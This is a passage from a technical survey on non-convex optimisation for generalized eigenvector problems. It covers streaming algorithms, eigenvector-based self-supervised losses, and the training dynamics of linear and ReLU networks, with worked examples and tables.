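The bound has an extra factor of the dimension compared with the streaming PCA bound, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to their proof, not the algorithm. It also depends polynomially on κ(B) and applies only after a number of samples that grows with the dimension. Setting the step size β requires knowing the eigengap, as in the basic theory of Oja's rule. Unlike the method of Li and Jordan, Gen-Oja needs no second independent sample, but the user must tune two step sizes.

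### A moving multiplier

Chen and colleagues derive a streaming method from the Lagrangian. For one vector, it replaces x by x − η(yB̃x − Ãx) and y by xᵀÃx. The update of x is a gradient step on L, and the update of y is based on the multiplier's value at an equilibrium with xᵀBx = 1, which is xᵀAx. The method needs no matrix inverse or rescaling, because the multiplier brings x to the right length.

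The method has been analysed in the limit where the step size goes to zero, assuming that A and B commute (AB = BA) and so share their eigenvectors. A run then has the same three phases as Oja's rule. In this limit, the number of samples needed for a squared error of ε is proportional, up to a logarithm, to 1/(ε(λ₁ − λ₂)²) times a factor that is κ(B) in the worst case.

The assumption that A and B commute is restrictive, and it fails even for the CCA example with one measurement in each set. The escape directions at a saddle come from the matrix yB − A. If A and B commute, this matrix has the same eigenvectors for every y. Otherwise, the eigenvectors rotate whenever noise changes the multiplier y, so progress along the escape direction at one step may be only partly along the escape direction at the next. Chen and colleagues suspect that the proof needs this assumption but the method does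 not. In their simulations with 500 dimensions, the method reached a global optimum in all three settings, including one in which A and B had unrelated random eigenvectors.

### Several eigenvectors from a stream

Gemp and colleagues treat the search for the top k generalized eigenvectors as a game with k players. The players have a fixed order, and each chooses a unit vector. A player's score is the generalized Rayleigh quotient of its vector minus a penalty for overlap with the vectors of earlier players. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its score by changing only its own vector.

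If the earlier players have found v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁ exactly, scaled so that vⱼᵀBvⱼ = 1, the score of player i for a vector v is

vᵀ(A − Σⱼ λⱼBvⱼvⱼᵀB)v / vᵀBv,

with the sum running over j = 1, …, i − 1. This is another generalized Rayleigh quotient. The subtraction sets the first i − 1 eigenvalues to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the best choice is vᵢ if λᵢ is positive. In the running example, the first player finds e₂, the matrix for the second player becomes diag(2, 0), and the best remaining vector is e₁, with a score of 0.5.

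Once the earlier players have found their correct eigenvectors, every local maximum of a player's score is global. If the top k eigenvalues are positive and distinct, the game's only equilibrium, up to signs, consists of the top k generalized eigenvectors. Simultaneous gradient ascent does not cycle in this game, as it can in others, because each player's score depends only on its own vector and those of earlier players.

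With streaming data, the main part of the update is the scaled gradient above, and independent batches remove its bias. The penalty still requires dividing by √(vⱼᵀBvⱼ) for the earlier players, so Gemp and colleagues keep a running average of Bvⱼ for each player, which becomes accurate as the earlier players converge. Each step takes on the order of dk operations, compared with d²k for the best earlier general methods. Gemp and colleagues used the algorithm to compare the internal activations of neural networks at 1,000 times the scale of previous work. The guarantee is only asymptotic, so it gives no bound on the number of steps needed. They also recommend a separate adaptive step size for each dimension, because B makes the score much steeper in some places than in others.

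The games and scaled gradients above use unit vectors to avoid the constraint XᵀBX = I. Enforcing it after every step usually involves a matrix factorisation, and if B is known only through samples, one cannot check whether X satisfies it. *Optimization without Retraction on the Random Generalized Stiefel Manifold* (Vary, Ablin and colleagues, 2024) presents a landing method, which lets X leave the constraint set and gradually brings it back. Each update is the sum of two parts that are perpendicular on average. One improves the objective and the other reduces ‖XᵀBX − I‖². Because of this perpendicularity, X converges to the constraint set for any fixed positive weight on the second part, whereas an ordinary squared penalty would need a weight that grows without limit.

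For a batch of s data points, an update with k columns takes on the order of dks operations, and the method never stores a d × d matrix. After K steps, the error bound is on the order of 1/K with exact matrices and 1/√K with samples. These rates describe convergence to a stationary point of a general smooth objective, so they do not rule out convergence to a wrong subspace.

*Stochastic optimization over expectation-formulated generalized Stiefel manifold* also replaces the constraint with a penalty, so one has to consider the new stationary points off the constraint set.

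This 2024 paper proves that, if the penalty weight β is large enough, every such point is a strict saddle, where the curvature in some direction is at most −β/4 times the smallest eigenvalue of B. At these points, all eigenvalues of XᵀBX are 0 or 1, and at least one is 0, so some nontrivial linear combination of the columns of X is zero, just as x is zero at the origin of the rank-one loss.

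## Eigenvector losses in representation learning

An encoder turns an input such as an image into a short list of numbers, its features. Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without labels. A common method makes two views of each input, for example two random crops of the same photograph, and trains the encoder to give both views similar features. If this were the only goal, the encoder could meet it perfectly by giving every image the same features, which would be useless. Researchers call this failure collapse.

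### Agreement without collapse

Suppose the encoder is linear and computes K features Uᵀx, where U is a matrix with K columns. Let x and x′ be two views of the same input, both with mean zero and covariance matrix B, and let A be the average of xx′ᵀ, which we assume is symmetric. The average squared difference between the features of the two views is

2 tr(UᵀBU) − 2 tr(UᵀAU),

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. It is zero at U = 0, which is a collapsed encoder. The constraint UᵀBU = I rules this out by requiring each feature to have variance one and different features to be uncorrelated. The first term is then constant, so the best encoder maximises tr(UᵀAU). This is the generalized eigenvector problem for A and B, and each eigenvalue is the correlation of a feature between the two views.

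If the two views come from independent random changes to the same input, B − A is the covariance that these changes add. In the example from the last section, with A = diag(2, 1) and B = diag(4, 1), the changes add a variance of 2 along e₁ and none along e₂. The first measurement might be the brightness of a photograph, which the changes alter, and the second the width of an object, which they do not affect. Brightness varies more, but its correlation between views is only 0.5, so the best single feature is the width, which has a correlation of 1.

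Views of different kinds, such as an image and its caption, need separate encoders, and the same reasoning then leads to CCA. Deep CCA uses a neural network for each encoder.

### A penalty instead of a constraint

As in the last section, the constraint UᵀBU = I is hard to enforce when each step uses only a small batch of data. Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells (2023), in *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA*, instead minimise

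L(U) = −2 tr(UᵀAU) + ‖UᵀBU‖²

over all matrices U. To see why this works, let W = B^(1/2)U and M = B^(−1/2)AB^(−1/2), as in the last section's change of variables. Multiplying out the square gives

‖M − WWᵀ‖² = ‖M‖² − 2 tr(WᵀMW) + ‖WᵀW‖² = ‖M‖² + L(U).

L is therefore the squared error of a low-rank factorisation of M, up to a constant. If the top K eigenvalues are positive, the Eckart–Young theorem gives a minimum of −(λ₁² + … + λ_K²). One minimiser has columns √λ₁v₁, …, √λ_K v_K, where vᵢᵀBvᵢ = 1, and the others are rotations or reflections of it.

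For K = 1, L is four times the rank-one loss from the section on matrix factorisation, up to a constant, with B^(1/2)u in place of x. The minimisers are therefore ±√λ₁v₁, where the loss is −λ₁². For the running example, the stationary points are:

| Stationary points | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −8, −4 | Local maximum |
| (0.354, 0) and (−0.354, 0) | −0.25 | 16, −2 | Saddle point |
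| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1 | 8, 8 | Global minimum |

The first term of L rewards large features that agree, and the second stops them from growing without limit. With several columns, the second term also discourages duplicates, because it contains the squared covariances between features. Two equal columns along v₁ reach a loss of −λ₁² at best, the same as one column. Using v₂ for the second column lowers the loss by a further λ₂². In the example, this lowers the loss from −1 to −1.25.

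The second term has no weight to tune, unlike an ordinary penalty for violating UᵀBU = I. The columns of the solution span exactly the right subspace, although the solution does not satisfy the constraint, because the feature variances equal the eigenvalues rather than one.

The loss also avoids the biased quotients described in the last section. Its only product of averages is in the term ‖UᵀBU‖², and Chapman and colleagues estimate the two factors from independent batches, so ordinary deep-learning software can compute unbiased gradients.

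### Why there are no spurious local minima

Chapman and colleagues prove that every local minimum of L is global, for any symmetric A and positive definite B. Their proof works with W and M and shows that one can keep lowering the loss from any other point:

1. If W has a component along eigenvectors of M with negative eigenvalues, shrinking that component lowers the loss.
2. Otherwise, write W = VR, where V has perpendicular unit columns. For fixed V, the loss is a convex quadratic function of RRᵀ. At a local minimum it must therefore equal −‖VᵀMV‖², up to a constant.
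3. If the columns of V do not span a leading subspace, rotate one direction in their span towards a missing leading eigenvector. This steadily increases ‖VᵀMV‖², so the loss falls.

A guarantee on the number of steps needs further assumptions. Chapman and colleagues borrow a quantitative version of the strict-saddle condition that requires λ_K to be at least 15 times λ_(K+1). For example, if the tenth correlation is 0.6, the eleventh can't exceed 0.04. The borrowed result also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues. This holds for two independent changes to the same input but not for CCA in general, where the eigenvalues come in pairs ±λ. The standard theorem for noisy gradient descent also assumes a bounded loss, but L is unbounded. Chapman and colleagues suggest modifying L far from the origin but do not carry out the proof.

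### Experiments with the unconstrained loss

Chapman and colleagues first tested linear CCA on the MediaMill data set, using one pass through the data with batches of 5 to 100 examples. At every batch size, their method captured more of the available correlation than both Chen and colleagues' Lagrangian method and Gemp and colleagues' game, although the Lagrangian method was faster at the start. The game did worse here than in its original paper, where Gemp and colleagues first applied PCA to the data.

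For deep CCA, networks learned to produce 50 features from each half of a handwritten digit. An older method that computes correlations within each batch failed when batches had fewer than 50 examples, because the estimated covariance matrices were singular, but the new loss still worked. A third method captured about as much correlation as the new loss but converged more slowly and had an extra parameter to tune.

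In their largest experiment, Chapman and colleagues compared 82 brain measurements with 582,565 genetic variants in 33,333 people, using an ordinary laptop. When there are more variants than people, sample CCA can find perfect correlations in pure noise, even if the landscape has no spurious minima. They therefore used partial least squares, which replaces B with the identity matrix. All ten pairs of components remained strongly correlated on validation data.

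They also trained image encoders with 18 layers for 1,000 passes through the data and then fitted a linear classifier to the features. Barlow Twins and VICReg, the two methods in the comparison, also reward agreement and penalise correlated features:

| Method | Accuracy, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 92.1% | 71.4% |
| VICReg | 91.7% | 68.6% |
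| Unconstrained loss | 91.4% | 67.5% |

The new loss came last on both data sets, narrowly on the first and almost four points behind Barlow Twins on the second. However, it ran with settings optimised for Barlow Twins, so the table probably understates how well it can perform.

### The spectral contrastive loss

Contrastive learning prevents collapse by pushing apart the features of views from different inputs. HaoChen and colleagues introduced a version with an exact eigenvector interpretation in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021). For an encoder f, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

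−2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²],

where E denotes an average, x and x⁺ are views of the same input, and x and x⁻ are independent views.

Imagine a graph whose nodes are all possible views. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives a compact definition: the weight w(x, x′) of an edge is the probability of generating x and x′ from the same input. Let w(x) be the sum of the weights at x. The normalised similarity matrix S has the entries

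w(x, x′) / √(w(x)w(x′)).

If F is the matrix with rows √w(x) f(x)ᵀ, then ‖S − FFᵀ‖² equals the spectral contrastive loss plus a constant. Minimising the loss therefore factorises S, and the best features come from the leading eigenvectors of S. The spectral contrastive loss is also exactly the loss of Chapman and colleagues, −2 tr(UᵀAU) + ‖UᵀBU‖², where U has one row f(x)ᵀ for each view x, A contains the weights w(x, x′), and B is the diagonal matrix of the w(x).

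Suppose there are two images and four possible crops, two typical of each image. Each image produces its own typical crops with probability 0.45 each and the other two with probability 0.05 each. The entries of S are 0.41 for crops typical of the same image and 0.09 otherwise, and its eigenvalues are 1, 0.64, 0 and 0. One optimal encoder with two features gives (1, 0.8) to crops typical of the first image and (1, −0.8) to the others. The first feature is constant, so only the second separates the two images.

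The small overlap matters because without it the eigenvalue 1 would occur twice, and the best single feature could be constant or could separate the two images. With 60,000 images and no shared crops, the eigenvalue 1 would occur 60,000 times. An encoder with 512 features could then be optimal with any 512-dimensional subspace of that eigenspace, including many that don't reflect what the images have in common. The eigengap would be zero, as in the section on the unit sphere, and here the choice of leading eigenvectors is crucial.

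HaoChen and colleagues consider the graph of the whole population of images, which they describe as very sparse but not empty. In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023) object that realistic training runs almost never produce the same view from two images. The loss alone then cannot determine which of the equally good solutions training reaches, and they point to the network and the way it trains as the deciding factors.

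### What changes in a deep network

If the features of every view could vary freely, the spectral contrastive loss would also have no spurious local minima. But a network computes the features of all views with the same weights, so a change to the features that would lower the loss may be impossible, or possible only if the loss first increases.

Chapman and colleagues prove that when each network ends in a linear layer, the last layers are still optimal for the inputs they receive at any local minimum of the full loss. The loss there equals minus the sum of the squared top K canonical correlations between those inputs. This holds because, with the earlier layers fixed, training the last layers on their outputs is linear CCA with the unconstrained loss, which has no spurious local minima.

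The earlier layers can still get stuck. Suppose that a single earlier weight θ determines the highest correlation ρ(θ) that the last layer can achieve, and that ρ has two peaks, with heights 0.9 and 0.5. The loss is −0.81 at the higher peak and −0.25 at the lower one. The lower peak is a spurious local minimum of the full loss, even though the last layer is optimal there.

Other contrastive losses may be harder to optimise, even without the network. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives strong evidence that finding a local optimum is intractable in the worst case for several of them. It leaves open whether the problem is as hard on typical data.

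In *Dynamics Over Landscape*, Calder and Lee (2025) study the loss of SimCLR, a popular contrastive method that places features on the unit sphere. They argue that this loss has infinitely many poor local minima, in which the inputs collapse into a few symmetrically placed clusters. But their proof only considers moves that keep each cluster together. If the clusters are far apart, their second-order formula gives negative curvature for moves that separate different inputs within a cluster. When the encoder is free to make such moves, these points are saddles rather than local minima.

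Another part of their argument does not depend on this. If the encoder gives all views of an input the same features, the loss depends only on how the features are spread over the sphere, so an encoder that puts similar images side by side can have the same loss as one that scatters them. Calder and Lee conclude that training dynamics must explain the useful clusters. They prove, under a strong assumption about the augmentations, that clusters separate once a spectral measure of the network's gradients crosses a threshold. In experiments on shapes, images, text and differential equations, this measure rose sharply before the clusters separated. Why training reaches the threshold is still unexplained.

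### Do trained encoders find the leading eigenfunctions?

With infinitely many possible inputs, the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix become eigenfunctions, which assign a number to every input. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, show that the optimal solutions of many training methods, including some supervised ones, span the leading eigenfunctions of a suitable operator. They tested whether a network finds these eigenfunctions on a small data set of abalone measurements, for which they could compute the top 128 exactly.

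The best networks reached a correlation-based alignment score of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. Making narrow networks wider helped at first, but with three hidden layers the score peaked at a width of 512 and then declined. A wider network can represent more functions, so Zhai and colleagues suspect that the larger ones were harder to train in the same number of passes through the data. They also attribute the imperfect scores to non-convexity. Non-convexity alone does not explain them, since gradient descent solves the eigenvector problem, which is also non-convex. The deep network parametrisation, the limited training time and the particular loss could all contribute.

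*Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) compared losses on artificial data with known eigenfunctions. In the hardest test with polynomial eigenfunctions, networks had to find the top five of ten. The best versions of the spectral contrastive loss and a loss based on the Rayleigh quotient had mean squared errors of 0.11 and 0.15, respectively. VICReg's error was 0.48 at best. An unrelated function of the same size would have an error of 2. Varıcı and colleagues attribute VICReg's larger error to its biased estimates of the covariance, but VICReg also penalises low variance differently, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

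These errors are for individual eigenfunctions, which the basic losses cannot identify because rotating the features leaves the loss unchanged. To separate them, Varıcı and colleagues either add up the losses for the first one, two, three and more features, or solve a small eigenvector problem after training. *SelfTICA* (2026) gives a similar result for a simulated physical system with known slow patterns of motion. The trained encoder captured the slowest patterns, but they were not ordered or orthogonal. A linear step after training closely reproduced the reference eigenfunctions.

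Implementations of the spectral contrastive loss often rescale each feature vector to length one, which improved accuracy by about 10 per cent on one image data set. Varıcı and colleagues point out that, with this rescaling, the minimisers no longer correspond to the leading eigenfunctions.

Simon and colleagues looked at the order in which features appear. For a linear encoder, a simplified version of the Barlow Twins loss is ‖UᵀAU − I‖². Any K eigenvectors of A with positive eigenvalues, suitably scaled, bring this loss to zero, so its global minima include many that miss the leading eigenvectors. A small random start resolves the ambiguity. Near the origin, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue γ grows like exp(4γt), as in the power method, and reaches its final size at a time of about

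−log(s²γ) / (8γ),

where s is its initial size. For s = 0.001, this is 1.7 when γ = 1 and 3.6 when γ = 0.5. The leading features therefore appear first, one after another, and fill the K available dimensions before the others can grow. (Linear networks trained with labels show similar steps, as the next section explains.)

Simon and colleagues saw the same steps when they trained 50-layer image networks from small initial weights with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With ordinary initial weights the steps were less distinct, and for Barlow Twins and VICReg several features seemed to appear at a time. They did not immediately find steps with BYOL, a method without negative pairs. The theory also predicts which features the network learns, but these predictions carried over to deep networks less well than the order of learning did. For 50 features, they captured only a little over half of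 the subspace that the networks had found, even with a kernel measured after training.

*Drive vs. Decay* (2026) applies a similar analysis to joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict the features of one view from those of another. Close to collapse, each combination of an input direction and a feature direction grows or decays exponentially. The collapsed state is unstable exactly when at least one combination exceeds a critical strength, and the variance of the features then grows at twice the rate of the weights. In the unconstrained eigenvector loss, by contrast, any positive eigenvalue makes the collapsed state unstable. The formula for the variance in each feature direction requires the second-moment matrix of the inputs to have the same eigenvectors as the input directions in the analysis. A matrix estimated from samples generally does not meet this condition, but the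 paper gives a further argument that does not require it.

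## Linear neural networks

A linear neural network has layers of weights but no non-linear functions between them. With two layers, it turns an input x into W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and the entries of W₁x are the values of the p hidden units. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix of rank at most p, so linear regression can represent every function the network can. The loss is still non-convex because the two weight matrices are multiplied together, which makes the network a simple test case for theories about how layered networks train.

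### Training as factorisation

Let Sₓ be the average of xxᵀ over the training data, which we assume is invertible, and let C be the average of yxᵀ, where y is the target for x. Half the mean squared error is then, up to a constant,

½‖W₂V − T‖², with V = W₁Sₓ^(1/2) and T = CSₓ^(−1/2).

The constant is the error of the best linear map, which no choice of weights can remove. Training the network therefore means factorising T, and by the Eckart–Young theorem the best W₂V is the sum of the first p terms of the singular value decomposition of T. As with the generalized eigenvector problem, the change of variables from W₁ to V preserves the type of each stationary point but not the size of the curvature. If the inputs are whitened (Sₓ = I), then V = W₁ and T = C.

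In an autoencoder the targets are the inputs, so T = Sₓ^(1/2). The best network projects each input onto the top p principal components. An autoencoder with one hidden unit thus solves the original eigenvector problem.

### Subsets of eigenvectors

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, described all the stationary points of this loss. Let G = TTᵀ, which for data with mean zero is the covariance matrix of the best linear predictions of y. Its eigenvalues are σ₁², σ₂², …, the squared singular values of T. They assume that inputs and outputs have the same dimension n, and that the eigenvalues of G are positive and distinct. For weight matrices of full rank, the argument has three steps:

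1. With W₂ fixed, the loss is convex in W₁. The best W₁ makes the network's output equal to the regression's prediction, projected onto the span of the columns of W₂.
2. Setting the gradient in W₂ to zero as well forces this projection to commute with G.
3. Because the eigenvalues are distinct, a projection commutes with G only if it projects onto a span of eigenvectors of G.

Each such stationary point therefore keeps p of the n eigenvectors and drops the rest. Its loss is half the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, plus the constant. The only minimum keeps the p leading eigenvectors, and all other choices are saddle points. Weight matrices of lower rank give further saddles, which keep fewer than p eigenvectors. With singular values 3, 2 and 1 and two hidden units, there are seven kinds of stationary point:

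| Eigenvectors kept | Loss above the constant | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | Global minimum |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | Saddle point |
| 1 | 2.5 | Saddle point |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | Saddle point |
| 2 | 5 | Saddle point |
| 3 | 6.5 | Saddle point |
| None | 7 | Saddle point |

With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10 hidden units, there are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 eigenvectors, and only one of them is a minimum. In a separate paper, Baldi pointed out that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape, because fewer directions lead down from them. The network can leave the saddle in the table's second row only by exchanging eigenvector 3 for eigenvector 2, whereas all three eigenvectors lead down from the last row.

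Each row represents a family of weights, since multiplying W₂ by an invertible matrix and W₁ by its inverse leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged. A trained autoencoder has usually found the right subspace, but its individual hidden units are arbitrary mixtures of the principal components. Baldi and Hornik thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA. They also warned that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle, but considered this unlikely in practice, especially when each step uses only one or a few training examples.

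### More than two layers

Baldi and Hornik expected their main results to carry over to networks with more hidden layers, but did not prove it. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for squared error, any number of layers and any widths, showing that every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. The theorem assumes that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, that the data matrices have full rank and that the eigenvalues of G are distinct.

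*Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) replaces squared error with any convex differentiable loss, but requires the hidden layers to be at least as wide as the input layer or at least as wide as the output layer. The product of the weight matrices can then be any matrix, so the loss is convex in the product and only the factorisation makes it non-convex. Narrower layers require the special structure of squared error. Differentiability also matters, because deep linear networks have spurious local minima for some convex losses with kinks.

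The saddles of deeper networks are different, though. With one hidden layer, Kawaguchi shows that every saddle is strict. With two or more, some saddles have no direction of negative curvature. The smallest example has a single weight in each layer and a target of 1. With two layers the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)², whose Hessian at the origin has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. With three layers the loss is

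½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)² = ½ − w₁w₂w₃ + ½(w₁w₂w₃)².

The lowest-order term that depends on the weights is now cubic, so the Hessian at the origin is zero. The loss still falls if all three weights increase together, but only at third order. The origin is therefore a second-order stationary point with a loss of ½, and this landscape isn't benign in the sense of the first section, although it has no spurious local minima. The guarantee for perturbed gradient descent doesn't rule out returning the origin.

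A non-strict saddle need not trap gradient descent. Under gradient flow, the squares of the three weights all change at the same rate. If the product of the weights starts out negative, all three shrink in absolute value until the smallest reaches zero and changes sign. The product is then positive, and the weights grow until it reaches 1. Gradient flow ends at a saddle only if two weights tie for the smallest absolute value, or if at least two are zero from the start. The set of such starting points has zero volume. For x² + y³, whose Hessian at the origin also has no negative eigenvalues, the starting points that lead to the saddle fill a region of positive volume. Second derivatives alone therefore cannot distinguish a saddle that attracts a whole region from one that attracts almost nothing.

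Depth has a much larger effect on the time it takes to leave. Suppose that all L weights start at the same small value δ. Each weight w then obeys

dw/dt = wᴸ⁻¹(1 − wᴸ).

For two layers, the growth near zero is exponential and the escape takes a time of about log(1/δ). For more layers, the growth rate itself shrinks with w, and the escape takes about 1/((L − 2)δᴸ⁻²). The following table gives the time until the product of the weights reaches ½:

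| Layers | Start at δ = 0.01 | Start at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes the same scaling for any network, linear or non-linear, whose output grows by a factor of cᴸ when we multiply all its weights by c. Weights that start at size δ stay near that size for a time of order 1/δᴸ⁻², during which they either settle on a direction or shrink towards zero. The weak escape from the origin therefore comes from multiplying many small weights together and would remain with non-linear functions between the layers.

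### Plateaus and sudden drops

Return to two layers with whitened inputs, and suppose that the weights already line up with the singular vectors of C. Each singular value σ then has its own pair of weights a and b and its own loss ½(σ − ab)². If a and b start out equal, they remain equal under gradient flow, and their product w obeys

dw/dt = 2w(σ − w).

While w is small it grows like exp(2σt), so larger singular values grow faster. The growth stops when w reaches σ. The exact solution, which Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published in 2013, is an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at

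t = log(σ/w₀ − 1) / (2σ),

where w₀ is the initial product. Take singular values of 3 and 1, with both products starting at one millionth. The halfway times are 2.5 and 6.9, and the run looks like this:

| Time | Product for σ = 3 | Product for σ = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 5.000 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.000007 | 4.999 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.00005 | 4.549 |
| 2.5 | 1.564 | 0.0001 | 1.530 |
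| 3 | 2.869 | 0.0004 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 3.000 | 0.003 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 3.000 | 0.022 | 0.479 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 0.140 | 0.370 |
| 7 | 3.000 | 0.546 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 3.000 | 0.899 | 0.005 |

The loss has two plateaus, near 5 and 0.5, and each ends in a drop. The first occurs near the saddle at the origin. The second occurs near the saddle that keeps only the leading eigenvector, where the network computes the best rank-one approximation of C. Between times 3 and 5 the loss falls by only six per cent, but the second product grows more than fiftyfold. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The steps in self-supervised training from the previous section have the same cause.

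The second product's halfway time depends only on that product's singular value and starting size. As in the eigenvector problem, therefore, the delays do not compound from one saddle to the next.

With three layers the equation becomes dw/dt = 3w^(4/3)(σ − w). The network still learns the larger singular value first, but the halfway times from the same starting products are 33 and 99.

### Silent alignment

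This calculation assumed that the weights are aligned with the singular vectors from the start, which is not true of randomly initialised weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) shows that such weights become aligned during the first plateau, before the loss changes noticeably.

Near the origin the product W₂W₁ is negligible, and gradient flow reduces to

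dW₂/dt ≈ CW₁ᵀ and dW₁ᵀ/dt ≈ CᵀW₂.

Stacking W₂ on top of W₁ᵀ makes the early phase of training a repeated multiplication by one symmetric matrix, with C and Cᵀ in the off-diagonal blocks. As in CCA, its non-zero eigenvalues are the non-zero singular values of C and their negatives. The early phase is therefore a continuous-time power method, which turns the weights towards the leading singular vectors of C while the product W₂W₁ stays tiny.

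Martin and colleagues prove this for whitened inputs and a particular initialisation, where W₂ is zero and the rows of W₁ are random perpendicular vectors of length √(2ρ). Under these assumptions the equations have an exact solution. As ρ goes to zero, the squared error in the top k singular directions shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2(σₖ − σₖ₊₁)t), where σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is the gap between neighbouring singular values. In the example with singular values 3 and 1, this factor falls below 0.001 by time 2, when the loss has dropped by only nine per cent.

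The learning phase begins much later, at times proportional to log(1/ρ). If the network has enough hidden units, then after a time s·log(1/ρ) it has learned the singular values above 1/(2s) and almost nothing of those below. For ρ = 10⁻⁶, this threshold falls to 3 at time 2.3 and to 1 at time 6.9, which agrees with the table. Stopping early therefore has almost the same effect as limiting the rank.

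In the limit where the numbers of inputs, outputs and hidden units grow in proportion, the singular values fill an interval. The separate steps in the loss merge into a smooth decline as a threshold moves down through the singular values. In simulations, the loss fell in clear steps for a 24-dimensional problem, and the steps were much closer together in 96 dimensions. The alignment also slows when no gap remains at the k-th singular value. Its guaranteed rate is then 1/t instead of exponential, much as gradient descent on the sphere loses its exponential guarantee without an eigengap.

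The two phases separate cleanly only when the starting size ρ is extremely small, because the wait depends on the logarithm of ρ. One simulation used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰. At more ordinary starting sizes, alignment and learning overlap. Martin and colleagues expect the early alignment to occur without whitened inputs too, since the terms involving Sₓ vanish near the origin, but they have no proof. The results also cover only the network's fit to its training data. If the weaker singular values are mostly noise, stopping before the threshold reaches them should help on new data, but showing this would need a separate model of the noise.

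### Gradient noise

The noise in stochastic gradient descent could in principle change the order in which a network learns the singular values. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, find that it does not. They approximate training by a differential equation with random noise, and assume Gaussian whitened inputs, fresh examples at every step, and weights that stay aligned with the singular vectors and balanced between the layers. Each product w then evolves on its own. If the targets are an exact linear function of the inputs, the variance of its random changes per unit of time is

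2(η/b)L²(σ − w)² w^(4(L−1)/L),

where η is the step size, b is the number of examples per step and L is the number of layers.

This expression is zero at w = 0 and w = σ, with a single peak in between, at σ/2 for two layers and 0.6σ for four. The noise along a singular direction is therefore largest while the network is still learning that direction, and it disappears afterwards. It disappears because the network can fit every example exactly, so every example has zero gradient at the solution. In streaming PCA, a single sample still moves the estimate at the solution.

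Random errors in the targets bring back the noise floor. With two layers, an error variance of 0.1, a step size of 0.005 and one example per step, w should fluctuate around σ = 1 by about two per cent. This noise can't start the escape from the origin, because the gradient for every example is zero when all the weights are zero. Escaping requires a random start or an artificial perturbation.

In their main experiments, Corlouer and colleagues trained networks with 12 × 12 weight matrices, mostly with two or four layers, on a target with singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The networks learned the three directions in descending order, and the noise along each direction peaked before the network had fully learned it. The weights were not perfectly balanced or aligned, so the qualitative prediction does not require these assumptions to hold exactly. The predicted time scale was less accurate.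 In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent took 200 units of time to learn all three directions, while a simulation of the differential equation took 30.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

Most practical networks have non-linear functions between their layers. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, a hidden unit, or neuron, contributes a·max(0, wᵀx) to the output on an input x, where w contains its incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. The neuron is active on x if wᵀx is positive.

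Kawaguchi extended his theorem to deep ReLU networks by treating the activity of each path through the network as a random switch, independent of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over these switches gives a linear network, to which the linear theorem applies. But in a real network the inputs and weights determine which neurons are active, and this can create spurious local minima even in the smallest networks.

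Suppose a network with one ReLU neuron has to output 1 on both of the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights a = 1 and w = (1, 1) achieve this. With a = 1 and w = (1, −0.1), the network outputs 1 on the first input but 0 on the second, where the neuron is inactive. Small changes to the weights leave it inactive there, so they cannot reduce the error on the second input, and the error on the first is already zero. These weights are therefore a spurious local minimum. Without the ReLU, the gradient at the same weights would be non-zero.

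This example has a tiny data set and a neuron that has switched off, but Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that spurious local minima also occur without these features. Their inputs have a Gaussian distribution, so every neuron with non-zero weights is active on half of them. The targets come from a network of the same form with k neurons, whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of unit length, so a perfect solution exists. A computer-assisted proof established that spurious local minima exist for every k from 6 to 20. In experiments, gradient descent from random starts often ended in one, and more often as the networks grew. Neither noisy data nor a shortage of neurons can explain the failure, so this is strong evidence against applying the theorems on linear networks directly to non-linear ones.

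Giving the trained network slightly more neurons than the one that produced the targets made bad outcomes much rarer. An extra neuron can help by turning a local minimum into a saddle. Two copies of a neuron, each with half of its incoming weights, compute the same function as the original, so a stationary point of the smaller network is still stationary after the split. But the copies' weights can now change independently, and one of these new directions may reduce the loss.

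### Incremental learning in ReLU networks

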